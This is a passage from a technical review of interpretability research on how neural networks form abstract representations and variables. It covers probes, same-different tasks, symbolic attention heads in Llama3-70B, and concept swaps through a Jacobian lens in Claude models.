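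Ferry and colleagues saw something similar in their board-filling transformers, where the representations of related tokens came together only temporarily. That makes sense if a network has to begin and end with particular tokens. The result also fits Yang and colleagues' theory that abstraction depends on the targets as well as the inputs.

Hidden properties of the context may peak later. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models from the Llama and Qwen families play a text version of the monkeys' game. The model answered "left" or "right" for each of four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq", and was then told what it had won. Occasionally, the correct answers for all four words switched without warning. A player who tracks the hidden rule can correct all four answers after a single mistake, while one who learns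 each word separately has to relearn them all.

Zeng and Wang could identify the word the model had just read with close to 100% accuracy from any part of the network. The hidden rule was clearest in the upper third of the layers. There, a probe trained on some words and tested on others identified the rule with 92% accuracy in sessions where the model corrected itself after one mistake, and 81% in the other sessions. The rule isn't written in the text, so representing it takes more than recognising the same meaning in different words.

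In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) divides a transformer's work into a concept phase and an output phase. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction that raises its score at the end of the pass. In 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 small, what attention added to the residual stream was nearly at right angles, at every depth, to the direction of the word the model finally predicted. On average, that word became the leading candidate at layer 9 and remained so through the final layer.

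Oskin suggests that this protects the prediction. Attention averages information from many positions, so if it copied predictions, they would blur together. Turning the vectors that attention copies by 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size, which supports this explanation. But only five of the nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model, and Oskin's averages leave out the other four. "Concept phase" is also a generous term, because information that doesn't point towards any output word could be something as concrete as the identity of the previous token.

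Henry looked for seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, in 35 models. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts and measured how far apart the model's representations of the two groups were at each layer. Separation often peaked in more than one region of layers, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept in each model. The directions separating the groups at the early and late peaks had cosine similarities of only 0.12 to 0.41. The label "credibility" may therefore correspond to more than one direction in the same model.

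Neither the early peaks nor the late ones lined up with the vectors for relevant words, and there was no difference between them. Henry had predicted that early peaks would reflect individual words and late ones would reflect meaning. None of Henry's seven predictions was clearly supported by the study's own data. The second version of the paper also withdraws several claims from the first, including the claim that concepts form in a similar order in different models. The median rank correlation had been 0.47, but was close to zero in the new analysis. Another reasonable way of choosing each concept's main region gives 0.43, so the result depends heavily on the method. These data don't support a map of which layers handle which concepts.

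### Objections to probes and features

A probe may find information that the model never uses. In the digit network, probes could read 35 splits, but the task needed only two. The cross-condition test removed the other 33, but passing it does not prove that a model uses a property. In Zeng and Wang's game, the hidden rule passed the test with about 90% accuracy just before each new word appeared, even in sessions where the model failed to apply the rule.

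Zeng and Wang tried to show that the format of the representation matters by changing it. Further training on similar games raised the share of sessions with rapid correction from 16% to 76% and made the representation of the rule more abstract. Training models only to make the relevant directions parallel, with no practice at predicting the game, raised the share to 43%. This second kind of training helped when they applied it to middle or upper layers, but had no statistically significant effect when they applied it only to lower layers. The result suggests that format matters, but the training used labels for the rule that applied to each trial, so it may have taught the models about the rule as well as changing its format.

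The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku address this objection more directly, because they altered activity during a forward pass and changed the answer in a specific way. Yang and colleagues' results on Gemma don't address it, because they show only what a probe can read. Henry's map of the layers doesn't address it either. Henry cites experiments that removed concept directions, but those experiments measured how much closer together the two groups of texts became and did not establish an effect on what the model writes.

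Another objection is that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied them to transformers with random weights, and an automated scoring method often rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. A feature that responds only to the word "dog" looks meaningful, but it may reflect only the presence of that word in the input.

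Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of a sparse autoencoder, so sensible-looking features alone would prove little. The evidence from translation is better. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to respond in the same way to "small" and "小", and replacing a feature in it would not produce a correct Chinese synonym. This objection also doesn't apply to the digit network, because Bernardi and colleagues used no autoencoder and found no grouping by odd and even in the original images.

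Researchers also choose the labels. They look at the texts that activate a feature and decide what those texts have in common, and someone else might describe them differently. The macaque results are vulnerable to this problem because, with only four categories, "has limbs" could equally be "has thin parts that stick out", which is closer to a surface feature. The digit experiment is much less vulnerable, because Bernardi and colleagues tested every even split of the eight digits, and the two that stood out were the ones the network had been trained on.

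Lindsey and colleagues labeled the features before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. The success of the swaps also doesn't depend on what the features are called. But "antonym" may still be too broad a label, because the experiments involved opposites of two adjectives, "small" and "hot". They don't establish that the same features would help the model get from "buy" to "sell".

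## Whether networks represent relations and variables

Relations are a harder test of feed-forward networks than translation is. A network could in principle link "small", "petit" and "小" by storing the three cases separately, but stored cases aren't enough to recognize sameness, because two objects can be the same whatever they look like, including objects the network has never seen. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine (2021), called sameness the simplest question about an image that "has nothing to do with its features". Variables are harder still, because the network also has to keep track of what currently fills each role.

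### Early failures with "same" and "different"

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained small convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, a network saw a million simple line drawings and had to learn the rule that sorted them into two groups. The networks learned many of the rules about spatial arrangement, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on rules about sameness, and hardly beat guessing on a few. In the hardest puzzle, one shape had to be the mirror image of the other. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, report that people need about six examples on average to work out that rule.

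The puzzles differed in more than their rules, so the researchers also built two tasks from one set of images. Each image contained two small square pixel patterns. In one task the network had to report whether the patterns matched, and in the other whether they lay side by side or one above the other. Every network learned the spatial task almost at once. On the matching task, more than half of the runs never rose above chance when the image was more than 60 pixels wide. Enlarging the patterns made no difference.

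Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks were learning "subtraction templates", each of which subtracts the contents of one region of the image from those of another and gives zero if the two match. A template works for any pair of patterns, but only when they lie in its two regions. Larger patterns need no extra templates, but a larger image allows many more arrangements, and each arrangement needs its own template. This is a guess from the pattern of failures, since nobody looked inside the networks. If it is right, the networks had learned a comparison that generalizes to new patterns but not to new locations.

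The researchers concluded that abstract visual reasoning requires a way of picking out individual objects, presumably through feedback. Their evidence was a network that received each object in a separate image and learned the matching task easily. But the researchers had separated the objects by hand, and this network had no feedback either. So the original networks probably had trouble picking out the objects rather than comparing them, but the experiment doesn't show that picking them out requires feedback.

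A larger feed-forward network, ResNet-50, did much better in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). It had already learned to classify photographs, and after 28,000 training images it reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles, so the puzzles do not require feedback. With only 1,000 images, it still did worse on sameness than on spatial rules. Funke and colleagues think it is unfair to compare these image counts with people's six examples, because people have a lifetime of visual experience.

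High accuracy on a familiar kind of image is weak evidence of a concept, though. In another experiment in the same paper, ResNet-50 learned to tell closed outlines from open ones with 99.95% accuracy, but fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers similarly found in 2022 that networks that had learned to recognise sameness for some kinds of shape did much worse on others.

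Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, traced this fragility to the training method. They took the small designs that Kim and colleagues had tested and trained them on ten kinds of shape. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that make the total error as small as possible:

L₁(φ) + L₂(φ) + … + L₁₀(φ)

Here L₁ is the error on the first kind of shape, and so on. Most networks trained this way stayed at chance, even on kinds of shape they had practised. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that give a low error after a little practice on each kind:

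L₁(θ − α∇L₁(θ)) + … + L₁₀(θ − α∇L₁₀(θ))

The term α∇L₁(θ) is the correction from one round of practice on the first kind of shape. Starting weights that suit only arrows work poorly for polygons, so this method favours weights that capture what the tasks have in common. A six-layer network trained on all but one kind of shape scored about 95% or more on the held-out kind in all but three cases, and above chance in those three. The practice rounds use four to ten labelled images, so the scores may include a little learning about the new shapes. Even so, Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on the same images with the same network designs. Only the training method differed, so one-way wiring can't have caused the original failures.

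### Sameness inside a vision transformer

Unlike the experiments above, *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examined what the networks represent. It studied vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The team gave each of several pretrained models further training on two tasks. The simpler task is to determine whether two objects have the same shape and colour. The harder one is to determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The two best models, one of them a version of CLIP, scored at least 97% on new images in both tasks.

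CLIP processed the images in two stages. In roughly the first half of the layers, most attention heads connected patches of a single object. Attention between the two objects of a pair then peaked around layers 5 and 6, and on the harder task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. A person might solve the problem in the same order. Lepori and colleagues loosely compare the process to biological vision, where a forward sweep builds up the objects and feedback then helps to relate them. The transformer relates them in later layers instead of through feedback.

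The researchers then edited the model's activity. In the early layers, they could replace an object's colour without disturbing its shape, and the model's judgement changed accordingly. They also gave both objects the same colour code, one that matched no colour in the images, to test whether the model would judge them to be the same. It often did when the code was the sum of two real ones, less often when it was a blend of two, and never when it was completely random. So the comparison isn't limited to a memorised list of colours and shapes, but it doesn't work on arbitrary contents.

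The harder task gives better evidence because the model has to judge each pair before it can compare the judgements. Lepori and colleagues found one direction for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction at layer 5 to a pair of identical objects made the model behave, within the same forward pass, as if they differed, whatever their shapes and colours. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had no such effect, so the first result wasn't just due to general disruption.

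It worked in only two of the pretrained models. A vision transformer trained from scratch reached 76.5% accuracy on the simpler task and 50.1% on the harder one, which is chance. Adding two training goals, one that kept shape and colour apart and one that encouraged the two stages, raised accuracy on the harder task to 94.1%, but accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour was still only 77.4%. Feed-forward networks can represent "same" and "different" abstractly, but training on the task alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

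### Relations between relations

Lepori and colleagues' harder task is a version of one the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. In Premack's task, AA goes with BB and CD goes with EF, but AA does not go with CD. Premack thought language might make this kind of reasoning possible. Chimpanzees can learn the task after practice with symbols or with simpler same–different problems, while young children often struggle with it.

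Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, tested whether a plain multilayer perceptron could learn equality. They first trained the network to judge whether two items, each a list of ten random numbers, were the same. The network received both lists at once, and none of the test items had appeared in training. A network with one hidden layer judged the test pairs almost perfectly after somewhat more than 1,000 training examples.

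The way the researchers coded the items was crucial. If each item has an input unit of its own, a new item depends on untrained weights, as the last digit did in Marcus's digit-copying network. In a distributed code, every item uses all the units, so training adjusts all the weights. The network can then compare two items number by number:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₁₀ − b₁₀|

If two items are lists of numbers, the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries is zero when the items are identical and positive otherwise, whatever the numbers are. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute difference, so one hidden layer is enough. Geiger and colleagues give a small network of this type to show that a solution exists, but the trained networks may have found a different one.

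For pairs of pairs, they compared several ways of training.

| Network | Examples of the pairs-of-pairs task needed |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 |
| Two hidden layers | More than 20,000 |
| Two hidden layers, with item codes shaped by earlier training | More than 10,000 |
| A single-pair network used three times | Up to 2,000 |

An extra layer helped a great deal, as expected for a task with an intermediate step. For the last row, the researchers took a network trained only on single pairs and applied it to the first pair, to the second pair, and then to the two results. It scored above chance before seeing any pairs of pairs. But the researchers had arranged the three uses by hand, so the network did not discover the task's structure itself.

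With little training on the full task, this last network did well when the two pairs didn't match, as with AA and CD, and badly when they did. Cases where both pairs were "different" remained the hardest. The reused network may have started with several kinds of "different", as the hand-written network did on inputs other than 0 and 1, and had to learn to treat them alike.

Even 2,000 examples is far more than people need in similar experiments. The networks also learned the strictest kind of sameness, where the two lists of numbers are identical. Recognising that two photographs show the same apple would take more than matching identical lists. Still, these networks had no attention or loops, and they applied a relation between relations to items they had never encountered.

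In their later paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network of this kind does carry out the obvious algorithm, which judges each pair and then compares the judgements. They found the judgements only after rotating the activity, which means describing it by new axes that each mix many neurons. No neuron or group of neurons corresponded to a judgement, so someone who checked only individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network had no such step.

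### One sequence through Llama3-70B

Large language models learn from text rather than from labelled pairs. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each problem had two complete examples of a rule and one unfinished example, made from random tokens. With ordinary words it might look like this:

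lamp ^ river ^ lamp
spoon ^ cloud ^ spoon
tiger ^ brick ^

Yang and colleagues tested a transformer on word sequences that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB. After "tiger, brick", the next word should be "tiger" under ABA and "brick" under ABB. The words are arbitrary, so the model can't get the answer from knowing what usually follows "brick". It answered 95% of such problems correctly, and the researchers traced its answers through three groups of attention heads.

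Symbol abstraction heads work in the early layers. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the first "lamp" because the two words match. It mainly retrieves the first word's position within its example, rather than the word itself. This marks the second "lamp" as the A item. In "lamp ^ river ^ river", the head would attend from the second "river" to the first and mark the second as the B item.

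In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the text attend to the last item of each complete example. Both items carry the A marker, so the heads predict that the missing item is also an A. Retrieval heads in the later layers then attend to the A item in the unfinished example and copy its word, "tiger".

The researchers tested the first two groups with a carefully chosen pair of prompts, shortened here to one example each:

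| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| lamp river lamp, tiger brick … | ABA | tiger |
| river lamp lamp, brick tiger … | ABB | tiger |

Both complete examples end in "lamp", and both answers are "tiger". Suppose that the researchers copy a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries only words, the answer should remain "tiger". If it carries the role, the first prompt should now behave as an ABB problem, and the answer should become "brick", which is the right answer to neither prompt. Yang and colleagues measured the change with the score

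s = (brick′ − tiger′) − (brick − tiger)

where each word stands for the model's score for that word, and the dash marks the score after patching. If "tiger" leads by 4 points before patching and "brick" leads by 2 afterwards, s is 6.

Patching at the last item of each complete example identified a small set of heads in the early layers, and patching at the end of the text identified another set in the middle layers. The test for retrieval heads used two prompts that followed the same rule but had the two words in the unfinished example swapped. Patching a head that carries the word itself should then change the answer, and the heads that had this effect were in later layers.

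The researchers checked that the model needs these heads by disabling them one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. For each group, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to lower the probability as much.

Ordinary induction heads, which earlier research had found in many transformers, could not solve this problem. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, but "brick" had not appeared before. The heads that scored high on this copying behavior were mostly different from the symbolic induction heads, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13.

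So a one-way network trained on ordinary text can develop something very like a variable, though an imperfect one. The outputs of the first two groups of heads depended mainly on the role but also slightly on the particular word, which might help explain why language models sometimes reason less well about unfamiliar contents or altered analogies. The patching and ablation tests each used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. In both rules, the A item is always the first item of its example, so "A" may simply mean "first". That is still a role that any word can fill, though a simpler one than "lover" or "loved".

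### Data or architecture

Attention seems well suited to representing variables. Griffiths and colleagues compare it to looking something up in a computer's memory, since information at one position can direct the model to another. If variables depend on attention, the finding in Llama3-70B would provide little evidence about feed-forward networks in general.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested this by training networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task. Each input had five tokens, made up of one complete example and the first two items of another. For "lamp river lamp tiger brick" the answer is "tiger", and for "lamp river river tiger brick" it is "brick". Li and Webb chose the four different tokens at random from the vocabulary for each input.

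Their standard network was a transformer with the design of GPT-2 small. Like Llama3-70B, it developed symbol abstraction heads, three of them in a single early layer, but it applied the rule without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The last position held the two candidate tokens, "tiger" and "brick", in separate parts of its activity, one for each role. Over the middle layers, the network rotated this activity by an amount that depended on the rule, so that the right token ended up in the part that determined the output. Probes trained on one rule and tested on the other fit this account. They tracked which token had which role up to layer 4, and which token was the answer from layer 7 onwards.

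Li and Webb then measured how far a network relied on a general representation of the role. They averaged the activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e(A), and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens to get e(B). What is peculiar to each token should cancel out in the difference between the two. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activity z at the third token in every layer:

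z → z − e(A) + e(B)

On an ABB prompt they did the reverse. The input stayed the same, so a network given the ABA prompt "lamp river lamp tiger brick" still received "lamp" as its third token. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network now gave exactly the answer the other rule requires, in this case "brick".

| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
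|---|---|---|
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Near 100% from 500 tokens |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two rules | 95% with ten rules |
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |

The result for training examples is the least informative, because networks with very few examples never learned to solve new problems at all. The last row is more informative. For this test, Li and Webb made some tokens appear only as A and others only as B during training. When this applied to every token, a network could succeed by remembering which tokens were which, without comparing anything. The flip rate was needed to reveal how each network was solving the problems, because all these networks were almost perfect on ordinary test problems.

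The researchers also reversed the roles at test time, so that tokens seen only as A in training now appeared as B. The transformer failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each tied to one role, but succeeded with a much larger vocabulary, even though no token had filled its new role before. A plausible reason is that the roles of 100 tokens are easy to memorize, but with thousands of tokens it is easier to learn to check whether the third token matches the first. More varied training data might also have helped the networks that failed on "hedgehog" as an object.

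A network with a flip rate near zero may still develop a general representation later. Li and Webb measured the vocabulary figures when accuracy first reached 95%. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply much later in training, although accuracy had little room left to improve. A much smaller transformer, with two layers instead of twelve, already had a flip rate of 96% when it first mastered the 50-token task. This gives some support to Lunt's suspicion that spare capacity can delay the formation of abstractions. The large network eventually formed an abstraction, after more than six times as much training as it had needed to get the answers right.

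Changing the architecture made much less difference. With a vocabulary of 10,000, Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help with symbols. One version had separate MLP-block weights for each position, and another used the same vector as query, key and value. Both still had flip rates of 100%. A third replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with a small learned network, and its flip rate averaged about 90%.

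The next experiment used a network without attention, a multilayer perceptron with four blocks, each of which added its result to a running vector, as a transformer layer does. It received all the token vectors joined into one list. It had no loops and no mechanism that copies information from one position to another depending on the content. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, and it also handled reversed roles perfectly with the large vocabulary. It took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, so attention made learning faster but was not essential.

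### Binding a name to an attribute

In the ABA task, the network has to choose between two tokens. Li and Webb's other task requires it to remember which items belong together. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall", because the last token is "Bob" and Bob was paired with "tall". The actual inputs consisted of arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so the network could not infer an attribute from the name alone.

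Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier found that language models use binding identifiers to handle such lists. The model adds the same tag to the vectors for "Alice" and "friendly", and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the attribute that has Bob's tag. Smolensky's method needed multiplication because it put every role and filler into a single vector. In a transformer each token has its own vector, so adding a tag is enough.

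To test for these tags in their transformer, Li and Webb compared two prompts with the same answer, "friendly":

| Prompt | Place of Alice's pair |
|---|---|
| Alice friendly Bob tall Alice | First |
| Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | Second |

The researchers copied the output of individual heads at the last token from the first prompt into the second. If a head carries the tag for the first pair, this should make the network answer "tall", because the first pair in the second prompt is Bob and "tall". Two heads in the earliest layer had this effect. If these heads had carried only the name "Alice", the answer should not have changed.

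The researchers also swapped the two tags directly, by subtracting the average vector for one and adding the average for the other at the last token. They computed the averages from half of the names and tested the swap on the other half. In the standard transformer, the swap changed the answer to the other person's attribute 100% of the time. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies. When every token could serve only as a name or only as an attribute in training, the rate fell to 44%. A perceptron also reached 100% on this task, but it needed eight blocks instead of four.

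### What the perceptron proves

Li and Webb leave open how the perceptron does this. At least one simple method is available to it. Let d be the total difference between the third token's vector and the first one's, as in the comparison of single pairs, and compute

r = ReLU(1 − kd)

If the tokens are the same, d is 0 and r is 1. If they differ, a large enough k makes r equal to 0. Now suppose that every number in the token vectors lies between 0 and 1, and let x₄ and x₅ be matching numbers from the fourth and fifth tokens. The network can then output

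ReLU(x₄ − (1 − r)) + ReLU(x₅ − r)

The output is x₄ when r is 1, because the second term is then zero, and x₅ when r is 0, because the first term is. Applying this to every number in the vectors copies the whole fourth token under ABA and the whole fifth under ABB, whatever the tokens are. Changing r has the same effect as Li and Webb's role swap.

The trained perceptron may work quite differently from the sketch, but the sketch helps show what a flip rate of 100% establishes. A single number, r, holds the rule for all 10,000 tokens, and changing it changes the answer as predicted. This refutes the claim that a feed-forward network cannot hold a variable. It also goes against the idea that a network needs attention, or other built-in machinery for symbols, to learn one.

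On the other hand, r only switches between two fixed places in the input, since the input always has five tokens and the candidate answers are always the fourth and fifth. Similarly, a tag in the binding task may mean no more than "first pair" or "second pair". The perceptron also uses one table of token vectors for all positions, so it already treats "lamp" as the same item wherever it occurs. Marcus criticized networks that have to learn this separately for each position. The transformers trained from scratch reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B. Li and Webb suspect that the others appear only when the training data include more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies.

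The results also partly support the view that abstract thought needs symbols. Yang and colleagues say that their findings count against the need for innate symbol-processing machinery, but partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model solved the problem by developing symbol-like parts. Li and Webb's reversed-role tests also support this view, since the networks whose flip rates were low because they relied on token associations failed when those associations changed. The dispute is then more about how general the variables in one-way networks are, and what training produces them, than about whether such networks can have variables.

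A stricter test would train both kinds of network on lists of two or three people and then test them on lists of six, including some names that had appeared in training only as attributes. Researchers would swap two people's tags and ask about everyone on the list. If only those two people's attributes changed places, the network would have variables that work independently of one another and of the list's length. The perceptron would probably fail, because its weights for the later places in the list would have had no useful training. A transformer has a better chance because it uses the same weights at every position, so the choice of architecture might matter in this test.

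## Whether a model uses its abstract representations to reason

A concept can be readable inside a model even if the model doesn't use it. In Zeng and Wang's game, models often represented the hidden rule just before failing to apply it. Some of the interventions described so far show that models do use particular concepts, such as "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in that case the word was in the prompt. Reasoning often requires a model to work out something the text doesn't mention and then use it to take another step.

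Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a representation that a model doesn't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The post summarises *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues identified concepts that Claude models had not stated and changed those concepts partway through a forward pass.

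### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to turn the residual stream at a middle layer into words. It takes the table that normally converts the model's final vector into a score for every token and applies it to the middle layer's vector instead. This works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because later layers change how the stream encodes information. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to correct for these changes.

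Take the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Nudge one of its numbers slightly, let the rest of the pass run, and record how each number in the final layer changes, both at position t and at later positions. Dividing these changes by the size of the nudge gives a table of rates called a Jacobian. (In practice, software calculates the rates directly, without any nudging.) The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

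J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To read a vector h from that layer, multiply it by J(ℓ) and treat the result as if it had come from the final layer:

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here, norm is the model's usual rescaling function, and U is the table it uses to score tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's interpretation of the vector.

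The averaging is meant to separate a concept from how the model is using it on a particular prompt. Suppose a layer represents "spider" while the model is working out how many legs an animal has. Strengthening the pattern on that prompt makes the model more likely to write "eight". On most other prompts, it doesn't have that effect but makes the model more likely to mention spiders at some point. The average therefore links the pattern to "spider" rather than "eight".

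The lens gives each token a direction in the stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes it as the one in which a small change raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these directions can produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to vectors that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually no more than 25.

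In one demonstration, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The copied sentence didn't include any of the calculation. But the lens only reads the model's activations, so this result alone doesn't show that the model used these representations to reach the answer.

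### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position in a range of layers, the answer changed to "6".

A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions in the stream. Suppose that the stream has only three numbers, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (1, 1, 0), and the current vector is

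(5, 1, 7) = 4 × spider + 1 × ant + (0, 0, 7)

Exchanging the 4 and the 1 gives

1 × spider + 4 × ant + (0, 0, 7) = (5, 4, 7)

The remainder, (0, 0, 7), doesn't change, and the pass continues from the new vector.

The earlier swap from "Soccer" to "Rugby" did not show whether the direction represented the sport or only the word the model was about to write. Here, if the direction had represented only the next word, the model would have written "ant". It wrote the number of legs an ant has, so a later step must have used the swapped pattern as information about the animal.

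Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer became the correct one for the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are far too high to be coincidence, but many swaps still failed.

Swaps of the unspoken concept ("spider") typically took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer ("8" for "6"), which suggests that the model represents the animal before the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of "eight", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

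Other swaps changed different kinds of unspoken steps.

| Task | Concept swapped | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night" | "Fight" to "light" | "Coming fight" to "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "小" (small) in Chinese | English "big" to "long" | "大" (big) to "长" (long) |
| Choose A or B, after hearing that choosing A had a good result | "Repeat" to "switch" | A to B |

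In the couplet, the swap changed the word before the rhyme, so the model was already using the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it. In the second task, English directions controlled an answer in Chinese, which fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that English and Chinese share features.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. For 90 two-step questions, they built a separate representation of each unspoken concept by averaging the model's activity over prompts that hinted at it in different ways. They split this representation into the part inside the J-space, which typically made up 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part alone redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its original level. So most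 of what a probe could read about a concept has little effect by itself on this kind of reasoning.

### Steps of a calculation

Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The obvious method has the intermediate results 21 and 42, and both showed up in the lens in that order. Neither they nor 49 appeared in the first third of the layers. All three then rose in the rankings together. 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer.

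This is what a chain of reasoning should look like in a network without loops, with each result appearing in a later layer than the one it depends on.

### One concept, several questions

A concept is more useful if the model can apply it to more than one kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about the capital of France, the language most people speak there and the continent it is on. Making the same swap from "France" to "China" inside the model changed the answers to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic argues that if the model had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

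That counts against Lunt's suspicion that wide networks store unconnected versions of the same idea, at least for well-known countries.

The full experiment gave weaker results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the intended answer the model's first choice. Subtracting twice as much of the old concept and adding twice as much of the new one raised this to 101.

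Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of "three" may not align with the direction for the word "three". The calculation above shows that some numbers do enter the J-space, at least in Opus 4.5. The trials show that the model can use one representation to answer several questions, but not that it usually does.

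### Tasks that bypass the J-space

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read its instructions.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
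| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often whether the task was to name the language, reason about it, continue the passage or spot the intrusion. But changing the representation of the language affected almost only the naming and reasoning tasks. A probe alone could not have shown which tasks used the representation. The scoreboard comparison therefore holds for only some tasks, even with the same model and text.

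A second experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a text, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model had the line length in every case but represented it in the J-space only when a question required it.

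The researchers also ablated the J-space more broadly, removing the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to write next. With the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores for judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding facts in a passage hardly changed. Scores for analogies, summaries, translation and trivia fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

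This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because any damage to a model may disrupt difficult tasks more easily than simple ones. The Spanish experiment doesn't have this problem, since the swap left the model fluent and caused it to give a specific wrong answer.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the contrast as one between flexible and automatic processing. That fits the Spanish experiment, but it fits the ablation results less well. After ablation, the model could still pick the odd one out of a group but could not answer trivia questions, which looks like simple recall. The researchers suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it. The experiments do show that some tasks depend on these representations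 while others use the same information without them.

### Three bands of layers

The J-space works as a shared store only in the middle of the network. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens mostly gives noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it gives concepts that often persist across tokens. In the last few layers, it mainly gives the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these three ranges of layers the sensory, workspace and motor bands.

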